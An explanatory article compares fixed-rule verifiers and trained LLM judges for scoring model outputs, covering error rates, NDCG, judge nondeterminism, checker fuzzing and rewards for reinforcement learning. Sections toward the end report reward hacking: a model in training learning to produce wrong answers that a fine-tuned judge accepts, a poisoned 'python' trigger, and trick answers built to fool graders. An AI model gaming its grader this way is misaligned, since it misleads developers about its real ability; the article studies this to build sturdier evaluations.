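# Fixed-Rule Verifiers and Trained Judges for Scoring Model Outputs

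## What verifiers, judges and rankers do

A language model can give several different answers to the same question, and a search system returns a list of results. When there are many outputs to check, people use software to decide which are right or which is best. This software, called a scorer, takes an output and returns a number or a verdict. *Standard Scorers*, a page in the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software Inspect, describes a scorer as comparing a model's output with a target. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "grader" for much the same thing, and other authors use "checker" or "reward model".

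Take a quiz question. A bag holds three red marbles and one blue one, and someone draws a marble without looking. What is the probability that it is red? A model answers four times:

- A: One marble in four is blue, so 1/4.
- B: There are three reds to one blue, so 3.
- C: Three of the four marbles are red, so 3/4.
- D: There is one blue to three reds, so 1/3.

Each of these four outputs is a candidate, and together they form the candidate pool. C is correct, and a written record of that is a label. The quiz's answer sheet gives 0.75, which is a reference answer, a stored correct answer that a scorer can compare with an output. A ranker is anything that puts the candidates in order of preference. Suppose the model itself is the ranker and orders its answers A, D, C, B.

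Either a fixed-rule verifier or a trained judge could score this pool. A fixed-rule verifier is a program with no trained parameters. It might compare the last number in each answer with 0.75, or run generated code against a set of tests. A trained judge is a model that scores outputs using what it has learned. Some trained judges are general language models with grading instructions in the prompt. Others are trained specifically to grade, which for reasoning problems usually means learning to distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones, according to *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025). According to Anthropic, code is fast, cheap and reproducible but can fail when a valid answer has an unexpected form, while a model can handle open-ended answers but costs more and needs calibrating against human graders.

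### Three uses of a score

When an evaluator only wants a figure to report, the scorer marks each answer and the software averages the marks. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives the example of a run with one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one crash during scoring and one judge reply that the software cannot parse. The accuracy is 0.5, because only two of the four samples produced a verdict. Under this policy, a grader model's failures reduce the number of answers used to calculate the result.

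Scorers can also choose among samples. In best-of-N, a model generates N outputs and the one the scorer rates highest is kept. In *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (2026), a model wrote five short answers to each question about a video, each verifier scored the answers one at a time, and the top-scoring answer was selected. The gain depends on the pool of answers as well as the scorer. In one of the paper's two question sets, only 9% of the pools contained both a correct and an incorrect answer, so in the other 91% no scorer could have changed whether the chosen answer was correct.

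The third use is rewarding a model in training, where the model learns the scorer's mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of this practice. The model answers a question several times, a verifier gives each answer a 1 or a 0, and training pushes the model towards the answers that score above the average for that group of answers. In a common algorithm called GRPO, each answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

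In the marble pool, if the verifier accepts only C, the rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. C gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each. If the verifier wrongly rejects C and accepts nothing else, all four rewards and advantages are zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. If it accepts only A by mistake, A gets the +1.73, and training makes a wrong answer more likely. One experiment in the survey deliberately used a checker that rewarded wrong answers to arithmetic problems whenever they carried the trigger "python". The trained model solved 0.6% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a clean checker.

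### Counting mistakes

A fixed-rule verifier that compares text character by character rejects C, because "3/4" and "0.75" are different strings. Rejecting a correct output like this is called a false negative. If a judge accepts B because the sentence about three reds to one blue sounds sensible, it has accepted a wrong output, which is called a false positive.

Precision and recall summarise these errors over many outputs. Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are right, and recall is the share of right outputs that the scorer accepts. For example, 25 quiz questions with four candidate answers each, one of them right, give 25 right answers and 75 wrong ones. A scorer that accepts 20 of the right answers and 2 of the wrong ones has a precision of 20/22, or 0.91, and a recall of 20/25, or 0.80.

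Precision depends on what share of the candidates are right. If the same scorer, with the same error rates, grades a harder quiz on which only 5 of the 100 candidates are right, it will accept 4 of those and, on average, about 2.5 of the 95 wrong ones. Its precision drops to about 0.61.

For mathematics, Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers reach a precision of at least 0.99, with an average recall between 0.86 and 0.93. Nearly every answer they accept is right, but they reject roughly one right answer in ten. These figures count an answer as right if its final result is correct. If the designer wanted sound reasoning, accepting a correct result with faulty working is also a false positive. For example, a program that checks only the final number would accept "marbles are round, so 3/4" whenever 3/4 is the correct result.

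Ranked lists are usually scored with normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which takes order into account, unlike accept/reject decisions. NDCG runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for correct candidates near the top. A correct candidate at position r gets a credit of 1/log₂(r + 1). The score is the sum of these credits divided by the sum for the best possible order.

With one right candidate the best possible total is 1, so the score is just the credit for that candidate's position. C scores 1 in first place, 0.63 in second, 1/log₂(4) = 0.5 in third and 0.43 in last. The model's own order, A, D, C, B, therefore scores 0.5, which is worse than the 0.64 that shuffling the four candidates at random would score on average. To interpret an NDCG score, the reader needs to know how many candidates were in the pool and how many of them were right.

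The choice of scorer can also determine which measure improves. *ECPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ranks entities mentioned in documents and cites passages to support each one. On one dataset, the paper compares two ways of picking the best of several outputs, each using ten model calls per decision. Picking with a trained reward model gave an NDCG of 0.72, and picking with a fixed-rule verifier gave 0.69. On a stricter version of NDCG, which gives credit only when the cited evidence is valid and is enough by itself to identify the right candidate, the reward model scored 0.46 and the verifier 0.53. The verifier's lead there is weaker evidence in its favor than it looks, because the stricter measure uses the same kind of verifier to decide what gets credit.

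### Deterministic, label-free, reference-free

People often run three properties of a scorer together, and a good deal of confusion follows.

A scorer is deterministic if it always gives the same input the same score. Ordinary programs usually are. For a language model, the standard approach is to set the temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice, to zero. This helps but doesn't guarantee identical scores. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four judges ten times each on identical inputs at temperature zero. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts between runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped between 5% and 10%. The study did not isolate a cause, but the suspected causes are how cloud services batch requests and route them through the hardware.

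Other tests also found that some judges repeat their scores more consistently than others. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models re-mark the same 15 items from Thai bar-exam essays at temperature zero. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, self-agreement was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested two OpenAI judges on pairs of answers chosen to be close in quality and found that they departed from their own majority verdict 13.6% of the time at the default temperature. Setting the temperature to zero reduced these departures but did not eliminate them.

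How much these flips matter depends on how the verdicts are used. In Ayyagari's study, they largely averaged out for the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the models at the top of its leaderboard were the same in all ten runs. In best-of-N, a single flipped verdict can change which answer is selected, as it can between C and D in the marble pool.

Inspect's default judge prompts deliberately include a fresh random code in every request to defend against text in an answer that could steer the grade. UK AISI's *Model Grading* warns that rescoring old results may therefore not reproduce the original grades exactly.

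A scorer is label-free if nobody trained it on labels, showed it labels, or tuned it on held-out ones. A deterministic scorer isn't necessarily label-free, since a judge at temperature zero may return the same score every time and still depend on thousands of labelled examples. Labels often come from another scorer. *HSRM* (2026), which trains a verifier to pick the best of eight solutions, first labelled its sample solutions with a fixed program, then sent those the program had not accepted to a language-model judge that was given the correct answer. The judge changed 7,650 labels from incorrect to correct and 138 from correct to incorrect. Most of these were right answers that the program had failed to recognise, and without the second pass the verifier would have been trained on those errors.

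When a general-purpose model is used as a judge, it can be hard to establish whether it is label-free. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given 60% of each problem in a popular mathematics test, could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. A judge that was trained on the test may well have been trained on the answers too.

A scorer is reference-free if it needs no stored answer. The program that compares each candidate with 0.75 is deterministic but still needs the answer sheet, and Inspect's mathematics scorer raises an error when a question has no usable reference answer. Trained verifiers can also need a reference. Those in *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), which describes a ByteDance reasoning model, are language models that take the question, the reference answer and the new answer as input. Even with the reference answer, the simpler of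 the two gave inconsistent results on whether 2¹⁹ and 524288 were the same. A judge can work without a reference when the criterion is general. UK AISI gives the example of grading whether a reply caters to a user's false belief, for which the judge needs only the grading instructions and the material being graded.

| Scorer for the marble pool | Deterministic | Label-free | Reference-free |
|---|---|---|---|
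| Program that compares the final number with 0.75 | Yes | Yes, but it holds the answer | No |
| Program that counts the marbles and checks the working | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge trained on past right and wrong solutions | Perhaps | No | Yes |
| Judge trained to compare an answer with the answer sheet | Perhaps | No | No |
| General language model with grading instructions only | Perhaps | Hard to establish | Yes |

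The entry "Yes, but it holds the answer" refers to a scorer that has a reference answer but no labels. A label marks a specific candidate, such as C, as correct. A reference answer gives the correct value, such as a probability of 0.75, and the program must find the candidate that matches it. The distinction is real but small, and calling such a scorer label-free means little because it already has the correct answer.

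### When a verifier becomes a second ranker

A verifier is supposed to check a decision that something else has made. In the marble pool, that means checking whether the working supports the answer. Suppose the verifier is a judge trained on thousands of labelled quizzes, where the right answer to a question like this one was usually a fraction between a half and one. It gives C the top score on that basis. C is the right answer, but the judge hasn't checked the working and would have given the same score to "marbles are round, so 3/4". The score is therefore not evidence that C's working supports the answer. If the score also helps to choose the final answer, the system gets credit for an ordering that came partly from the verifier.

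Hu and colleagues name this problem in the first version of their paper (May 2026), where they discuss the criticism that a learned verifier "has become a second hidden ranker". A second ranker is a problem only when people don't know it is there.

*Factorized Hypothesis Search for Evidence-to-Taxonomy Retrieval* (2026) describes a system that forms a hypothesis about which concept in a classification scheme some evidence points to. A language-model verifier then scores candidate concepts against that hypothesis. The verifier favoured the correct concept on 84.9% of calls, but this does not show that the hypotheses were sound. As a test of whether a hypothesis was good, the verifier's score had an AUROC of 0.510. AUROC is the chance that a good case outscores a bad one, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, so the score carried almost no information about the quality of the hypothesis. The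 paper therefore uses it only to reorder candidates that the system has already retrieved.

A high score for the right candidate doesn't show whether a verifier is only ranking candidates, because a verifier that works properly will also put the right one first. Finding the source of the preference takes separate tests. Hu and colleagues responded by using a fixed-rule verifier with no training or access to labels, and by removing candidate names, rank positions and the ranker's scores from the evidence before passing it to the verifier. They wrote that this makes their measures less vulnerable to the criticism. Their caution is justified, because a fixed rule can still carry a preference of its own. For example, the rule "Prefer the candidate with the longest working" is deterministic and uses no labels or reference answers, but it only ranks candidates.

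## Writing fixed checks and measuring their errors

A fixed check for the marble quiz finds the final answer in the model's text, puts it into a standard form, compares it with 0.75 and returns a 1 or a 0. The designer first has to decide which answers count as correct. "75%" and "3 in 4" are probably acceptable. "6/8" is right if the question asks for a probability and wrong if it asks for a fraction in lowest terms. "About 0.7" could reasonably be accepted or rejected. The program applies all of the designer's decisions, including any made without noticing.

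### From an output to a score

A fixed rule can extract the wrong answer from a model's output. For example, a rule that takes the last whole number in candidate C ("Three of the four marbles are red, so 3/4") gets 4 instead of 3/4. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, used three extraction rules to score one saved set of Qwen3-8B's answers to 1,319 school maths problems. Taking the last number in each answer gave an accuracy of 90.37%, and taking the number after a special marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which looked first for phrases such as "answer is" or a closing equals sign, gave 54.59% because it sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working.

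Some outputs contain no answer. When Verma limited the same model to eight tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), every response hit the limit and the model scored 0.08%. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it scored 93.18%. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), a test of small models on mathematics, sorts outputs into correct answers, wrong answers, responses with no answer that the program can extract, and requests that crashed or timed out. The last three categories count as incorrect in the accuracy figure, but readers can see how many of the failures had nothing to do with mathematics.

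An output can also contain more than one final answer. Suppose the right answer is 42, and a model boxes 42, then keeps working and boxes 84. *MATH-Beyond* (2025), which introduces a set of hard maths problems, counts rejecting such an output as a checker error. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, built a strict checker that rejects any output whose final answers conflict. Ray's rule is safer, because a checker that accepts any correct box lets a model box several guesses and get credit if one is right.

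Once the program has an answer, it normalises it by removing differences that don't affect the meaning. The checker in *Omni-R1* (2026), which describes a model that reasons with both images and text, strips spaces, punctuation and openings such as "Answer is". If the model's answer and the reference answer are both numbers, it compares them as numbers. If they contain mathematical expressions, it tests whether the expressions are equivalent, as x(x + 1) and x² + x are. Otherwise it uses a conservative text match, with a few special rules for things like multiple-choice letters.

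Designers can avoid much of this work by asking for the answer in a form that a program can read. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes a benchmark of very difficult maths problems in which the model submits a short Python function that must return an answer of a stated type, such as an integer, within 30 seconds. This solves the extraction problem, but the stored answers still have to be right. In June 2026 Epoch released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. When Epoch published *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious.

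### What a pass establishes

A pass from an answer checker means the extracted answer matches the stored one. It doesn't show that the working is sound or that the stored answer is correct.

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and check how it behaves. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models repair real software, uses two sets of these tests. One set checks whether the repair fixed the reported problem, and the other checks whether it broke anything else. Code that passes both works on the cases the tests cover, but it can still be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an attack on SWE-bench Verified, a screened version of the benchmark, that found a known-incorrect repair that passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks.

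Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6% of the benchmark, focused on problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected working code. The rate across the whole benchmark is probably lower, but it would be at least 16% even if every unaudited problem were sound. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and later estimated in *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken.

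A schema check tests structure, such as whether a request to a calendar program has a title, a date and a time, each in the right format. A pass means that other software can read the request. A request with the wrong date can still pass, so a designer who cares about the date has to write a separate check on the values.

Proof checkers give the strongest guarantee of the four. Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a small program, the kernel, can verify every step. A pass establishes that the proof proves the formal statement, but that statement may not mean the same as the original problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports one problem whose conditions nothing could satisfy, so a trivial proof passed. Other errors came from Lean's arithmetic. In the natural numbers, Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0, which can change a problem's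 meaning without anyone noticing.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from five benchmarks and their variants. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with a machine-checked certificate of the fault. These counts don't give an error rate because variants of one benchmark share many problems. Older versions of the proof software Lean also had a bug that let through at least three proofs from the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that the kernel had not properly verified.

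### The case for fixed rules

Fixed rules still have advantages over a trained judge. Their results are repeatable as long as the underlying software doesn't change. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, collected 307,420 verdicts from maths checkers and had to use a single version of one parsing library because its behaviour differed between versions. Fixed rules also need little compute. Xin's whole audit ran on five machines without graphics processors.

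When a fixed rule rejects a right answer, someone can read the code, find the line responsible and change it, which isn't possible with a trained judge because no single line of code determines its verdict.

The designer can also freeze a fixed rule before seeing any outputs. Some tolerance or extraction rule will often make a favoured system look better, and a designer who has seen the results may choose it unintentionally. *CausalVerify* (2026), which tests how well models estimate causal effects, counts an estimate as correct if it is within 50% of the true value. This generous tolerance stays fixed for the headline results. The paper reports results at tolerances from 10% to 100% only as a diagnostic, and the models ranked in the same order at each. A designer can freeze a judge's prompt too, but Ayyagari's repeated runs showed that identical prompts can still produce different verdicts.

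Any mistakes in a rule stay there once it is frozen, so it is best to look for them beforehand. Xin and Ray both found ways to do this with made-up answers, so a designer can test the rules without seeing any output from the systems being compared.

### Testing a checker with rewritten answers

Xin's method rewrites a correct answer in a way that cannot change its meaning, for example by adding a full stop after 1/2. If a checker rejects the new version, it has produced a false negative, which can be identified without any labelling. Rewrites that do change the meaning, such as adding one to a number, expose false positives in the same way.

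The audit applied 43 rewrites in 14 categories to 4,990 answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, and ran the results through four checkers. Xin counted a failure only when that kind of answer was within the checker's stated scope. In the table, Math-Verify is an open-source maths checker, LaTeX is a notation for typesetting mathematics and SymPy is an algebra library.

| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Rewrites that got any verdict | Share of failures due to whitespace and punctuation |
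|---|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 100% | 50.3% |
| Three-stage checker using SymPy | 87.3% | 87.3% | 17.5% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 100% | 93.0% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 100% | 74.1% |

The two Math-Verify rows are the same library with different settings, and their verdicts differed on 49.9% of the equivalent rewrites. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret when it is given with the checker's name but not its settings.

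Xin concludes that the main problem is untidy text, which is easy to fix, rather than difficult mathematical notation. The 93.0% figure somewhat overstates this, because whitespace and punctuation rewrites made up about half of the tests for that checker (15,704 of 31,266) and so were bound to account for many of its failures. The checker rejected 37.2% of them and 37.5% of the rewrites of answers written as sets, so it was no better with sets. It still makes sense to fix stray full stops first. Xin also points out that real models don't produce all these rewrites equally often, so the audit can't show how much any model's score would change.

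The SymPy checker failed differently, and only on answers it couldn't parse. It accepted every equivalent rewrite it could judge, so the parser needs repair rather than the comparison of equivalent forms.

The checker did have one serious fault with wrong answers. It treated two numbers as equal if they differed by no more than 0.01% of the reference answer. This allowance reaches 1 when the reference is 10,000, so the checker accepts 10,001 for 10,000 but rejects 10,000 for 9,999. It rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 when it was 10,000 or more. The overall false-positive rate on these answers, 16.0%, doesn't show that every error came from the larger references. When the reference is a million, the checker will accept an answer that is off by 100. Tolerances make sense for measurements and rounded decimals, but a checker should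 compare whole-number answers exactly.

### Fuzzing

Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of awkward inputs to see what breaks. Ray fuzzed checkers for simple arithmetic, short Python functions and tool calls, which are structured requests for actions such as scheduling an event or sending an email. For each kind of task, Ray wrote one checker with deliberate bugs and one strict checker, generated outputs designed to trigger the bugs, and recorded where the two checkers disagreed.

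The bugs were ordinary. The arithmetic checker accepted an output if the right number appeared early in the text, whatever the final answer was. The tool-call checker looked only for the required fields. The code checker accepted programs that printed the expected result without computing it. These checkers accepted 83.2% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 86.9% of the wrong tool calls and 55.7% of the wrong programs, while the strict versions accepted none. Ray planted the bugs and wrote the outputs to exploit them, so the rates show how many wrong outputs such bugs can let through, not how common the bugs are. The strict checkers were also tested only on the tricks Ray listed, so they may still accept other wrong outputs.

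Adding the fixes one at a time is more informative:

- In arithmetic, requiring a marked final answer cut the false positives from 100 to 28 out of 120. A check for conflicting answers removed no more, and a tighter numerical tolerance removed the rest.
- In tool calls, checking the tool's name cut them from 437 to 374 out of 500, and checking the values cut them to 187. Rejecting extra fields, duplicate fields and surrounding text brought them to zero.
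- In code, checking what the function returned, and ignoring what it printed, cut them from 55 to 26 out of 100. Tests on hidden inputs removed the rest.

The credit each fix gets depends partly on the order in which Ray added them.

Ray also tried some of the cases on existing software. Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong outputs, all of which mentioned the right number without marking it as the final answer. These are mistakes only if the task requires a marked answer. A SymPy-based checker rejected all 60, and both checkers accepted all 40 right outputs. A widely used schema validator rejected all 80 bad tool calls, but it couldn't parse any of them, so this result isn't good evidence that it can tell bad calls from good ones.

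These holes matter most in training, because a model that finds one gets rewarded for using it. In Ray's tests, blind trial and error on a fixed set of templates beat the buggy arithmetic checker within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the harm depends less on how often a verifier is wrong than on whether the model can learn to trigger the error. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards for a random 40% of questions, and the model still reached 72.0% on a maths test, compared with 75.9% when trained with clean rewards. The "python" trigger described earlier did far more damage, because the model could produce it at any time.

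### How errors change a comparison

For a reported accuracy, two error rates are enough to work out the effect. Let p be a system's true accuracy, a the checker's false-positive rate and b its false-negative rate. The checker accepts a fraction 1 − b of the right outputs and a fraction a of the wrong ones, so

measured accuracy = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p.

In an invented example, two systems have true accuracies of 0.60 and 0.70, and the checker has a = 0.01 and b = 0.14, which is plausible for a rule-based maths checker. The weaker system's measured accuracy is 0.01 + 0.85 × 0.60 = 0.520, and the better system's is 0.01 + 0.85 × 0.70 = 0.605. Both figures are too low and the gap has shrunk from 0.10 to 0.085, but the better system still scores higher.

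Now suppose the better system formats its answers unusually, and the checker rejects 30% of its right answers. The better system's measured score is then 0.01 + 0.69 × 0.70 = 0.493, so the weaker system appears to be ahead. The order reverses when the checker's false-negative rate on the better system passes about 0.26.

The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, had a similar problem. Its maths checker required every answer to end with a particular sentence. In *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, a user, ChuckMcSneed, queried one strong model's low score, and the maintainers explained that correct answers in other formats didn't count. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that scores rose by 4.66 points on average when the company replaced the checker and re-evaluated all 3,751 models. The scores of DeepSeek's models almost tripled,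 because they usually put their answers in boxes that the old checker couldn't read. The top 20 in mathematics changed substantially. The old rejections would have been correct if the leaderboard had been meant to test whether models follow a format.

Errors that affect every system about equally do less damage to a ranking. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports that Epoch AI said scores rose after the FrontierMath corrections but the models' order stayed similar.

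Anyone who knows a and b can run the formula backwards:

p = (measured accuracy − a) / (1 − a − b).

For the better system, (0.493 − 0.01) / 0.69 gives back 0.70. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges. *SALUS* (2026) applies it to a program that looks for faulty tasks in benchmarks where models turn questions into database queries. The paper measures the program's error rates on 200 hand-labelled tasks from each benchmark and, after correcting for them, estimates that about 37% of the tasks in the BIRD benchmark and 27% of those in Spider have annotation errors.

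The correction can be badly wrong if the error rates come from a different system. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two trained judges compare the models Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions. Gemma's true lead was 4.8 points. The judges' raw verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, and correcting both models with one shared pair of error rates put it 33.0 and 21.8 points behind. The shared rates did not account for the judges being much less accurate on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's.

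Using separate error rates for each model avoided the confident wrong answer, but the estimates were too uncertain to use. The formula divides by 1 − a − b, which was only 0.094 for one judge marking Gemma's answers, so any error in the measured accuracy became more than ten times larger. A fixed checker has the same weakness if its error rates are high. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers have an average recall of only 0.35 to 0.58 on general science questions, which means a false-negative rate of at least 0.42.

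### A procedure for measuring the errors

1. **Label a random sample of each system's outputs by hand**, without looking at the checker's verdicts. The scores themselves can't replace this step. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that what a developer can observe during training is not, in general, enough to detect wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

2. **Estimate both error rates for each system separately.** Small samples give rough answers. In 100 outputs from the invented better system, about 70 would be right and the checker would reject about 21 of those, which puts b somewhere between 0.2 and 0.4. If the checker accepted none of the 30 wrong outputs, a could still be as high as 10%. With so few labels, the plain share of right answers in the sample is at least as good an estimate of accuracy as the corrected figure. The error rates are still worth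 having, because a large difference between systems is a warning about the comparison.

3. **Score all the saved outputs with a strict and a permissive version of the checker.** The strict one might require a marked final answer, while the permissive one takes the last number it finds. If one system gains far more than another from the permissive version, look at its formatting before believing the ranking.

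4. **Read the outputs on which the two versions disagree.** The checker won't always be at fault. When the researchers behind *AutoVerifier* (2026) went through 80 remaining disagreements between their verifier and the recorded labels, 53 came from faulty annotation or ambiguity and 27 were errors by the verifier. Reading disagreements can't reveal a mistake that both versions make, so it doesn't replace the random sample. After any change to the rules or the reference answers, rescore every system and estimate the error rates again on outputs that played no part in the change.

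## Deciding when to use a trained judge

Some correct answers fail a fixed check however carefully the designer writes it. If the reference answer to a geometry question is π/4 and a model answers 45°, the answer is right, but a program that compares 0.785 with 45 will mark it wrong. A rule for converting degrees fixes that case but not "3 hours" and "180 minutes", or NaCl and sodium chloride. A trained judge can recognise many such equivalents without a separate rule for each. It can also score work for which nobody can write a rule, such as a research proposal.

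A trained judge's mistakes are harder to predict than a fixed-rule verifier's, and a model in training can learn to cause them. Whether a judge is worth using despite this depends on the task and on how people will use the score.

### How trained judges work

The simplest judge is a general model with a prompt, which needs no further training. For the marble quiz, the prompt would contain the question, the reference answer 0.75, candidate C and an instruction to reply "correct" or "incorrect".

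A fine-tuned classifier starts as the same sort of model. Its developers then train it on thousands of labelled examples until it reliably returns a one-word verdict.

Other judges write out their reasoning before the verdict. Given 45° and π/4, such a judge might convert the degrees to radians, find that the two match and accept the answer. Both prompted and fine-tuned models can work this way. Written reasoning helps when comparing two answers takes some calculation, but generating the extra text takes longer and costs more money.

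In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) built an early set of classifiers for checking answers against a reference. They drew their examples from 191,600 answers collected from 19 models on 24 question sets. GPT-4o labelled each example twice, and people labelled the difficult or disputed training examples and all of the test examples. The team also rewrote many answers in equivalent forms to teach the classifiers that different wordings can mean the same thing. The final training set had 43,204 examples.

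The smallest classifier, with half a billion parameters, judged 96.9% of the test set correctly. GPT-4o scored 96.4% when it answered directly and 97.0% when it reasoned first, but reasoning raised the cost of grading the test set from $13.09 to $20.15. On a second test set, built from question sets that the classifiers had not trained on, reasoning slightly lowered GPT-4o's accuracy.

The rule-based programs did much worse overall, partly because they had to grade kinds of questions they weren't written for. On mathematics alone, Math-Verify was right 86.7% of the time and the smallest classifier 94.6%. Even this comparison gives the classifiers an advantage, because the test set contained the same kinds of rewritten answers as their training set.

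### Specialised judges and general models

The xVerify classifiers did worse on an outside test than on their own test set, mainly in mathematics. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gathered 3,989 questions at university or competition level in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The model QwQ-32B answered them, and human experts labelled each answer. The classifiers were still right about 95% of the time in chemistry. In mathematics their accuracy was between 79% and 83%, compared with about 95% or 96% on their own test set, and they rejected at least a third of the correct answers.

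The specialised classifiers' performance relative to general models depended on how much the judges could write. With a limit of eight tokens, a nine-billion-parameter xVerify model had the best accuracy, 91.0%. A general model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reached 83.5%, although it accepted more of the correct answers. Judges that reason first returned no usable verdicts because they ran out of tokens.

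With room for about 4,000 tokens, the general model Qwen3-14B had an accuracy of 91.1% and a recall of 93.7%. The xVerify model had 90.9% and 88.7%. (The paper's recall figures for this model and for the smallest xVerify seem to have changed places between the two settings, but 88.7% is the higher of the two, so Qwen3-14B leads either way.)

Li and colleagues conclude that specialised verifiers are more accurate and general models more inclusive. This holds for most of the models they tested, but Qwen3-14B is an exception. Size isn't a safe guide either, since the larger Qwen3-32B had an accuracy of only 84.7%. A designer has to test the particular judge with the prompt and token limit it will have in use.

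### Rules and judges as training rewards

A scorer's accuracy on a fixed set of answers may be enough to choose it for reporting results, but is a poor guide to what happens when a model trains against it. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found this in mathematics in *From Accuracy to Robustness*.

Researchers took 1,000 questions from each of four training sets (MATH, DeepscaleR, ORZ-Math and Skywork-OR1) and collected 8,000 model answers. GPT-4o labelled whether each answer matched the reference. Two people checked 1,000 labels, including some from a science set, and their agreement with GPT-4o was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

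Three rule-based checkers graded the answers from the strongest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Precision was at least 0.99, but recall varied by dataset. The simplest checker, which mostly matches text, accepted 92% of the right answers on MATH and 78% on Skywork-OR1, the hardest set. Math-Verify accepted 95% on MATH and 88% on Skywork-OR1.

Math-Verify's recall also fell as the answering models got stronger. Huang and colleagues explain that strong models solve harder questions, which have more complex answers that the rules are more likely to reject by mistake. This skews comparisons between models, because the strongest model loses the most credit for correct answers.

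To see what judges could recover, the team gave them only the answers that Math-Verify had not accepted. About one in six of these was correct. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, an off-the-shelf reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, found about half of the correct answers, with a precision of 0.68. The team then had this model write many verdicts, kept those that agreed with GPT-4o, and fine-tuned it on about 20,000 of them, which improved both precision and recall. Another group's fine-tuned judge, general-verifier, did better still.

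Each judge then provided part of the reward for training Qwen2.5-7B. Math-Verify graded every answer first, and the judge graded only the answers Math-Verify rejected. In the table of results, the "Trick answers" column shows the highest success rate among six kinds of wrong answers that the team designed to win a judge's approval.

| Reward | Precision / recall on rejected answers | Trick answers accepted | Maths score, trained on DeepscaleR | Maths score, trained on Skywork-OR1 | Science score, trained on WebInstruct-Verified |
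|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | – | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Math-Verify alone | – | – | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| With the off-the-shelf 1.5B judge | 0.68 / 0.49 | 25.5% | 57.3 | – | – |
| With the same judge after fine-tuning | 0.73 / 0.62 | 35.0% | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| With general-verifier | 0.90 / 0.86 | 28.5% | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

Adding a judge usually helped, and it helped most in science, where the rules miss more than half of the right answers. The exception was the judge that the team had fine-tuned. It was more accurate than the off-the-shelf version on the fixed set, but after about 450 training steps on DeepscaleR, the model learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted. The reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell, and the training eventually collapsed. The 55.6 in the table comes from the run's best checkpoint,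 so it doesn't show the collapse. On the science questions, the model ended up slightly worse than before training.

Testing the judges on trick answers would not have predicted which training run failed. The off-the-shelf judge and general-verifier also accepted many of these answers, yet the runs that used them showed no signs of exploitation. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model in training wasn't strong enough to find the off-the-shelf judge's weaknesses. If so, a judge that isn't exploited in one training run may still be exploited by a stronger model.

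One recommendation is to prefer judges that give a direct verdict over those that reason first, because a bad answer may steer the reasoning. For each of six kinds of trick answer, an xVerify classifier with three billion parameters accepted at most 1.1%. When the classifier was used in the reward during training, its verdicts stayed close to GPT-4o's throughout. The model trained this way scored 21.7 on the AIME 2024 competition problems, compared with 15.3 for the one trained with rules alone.

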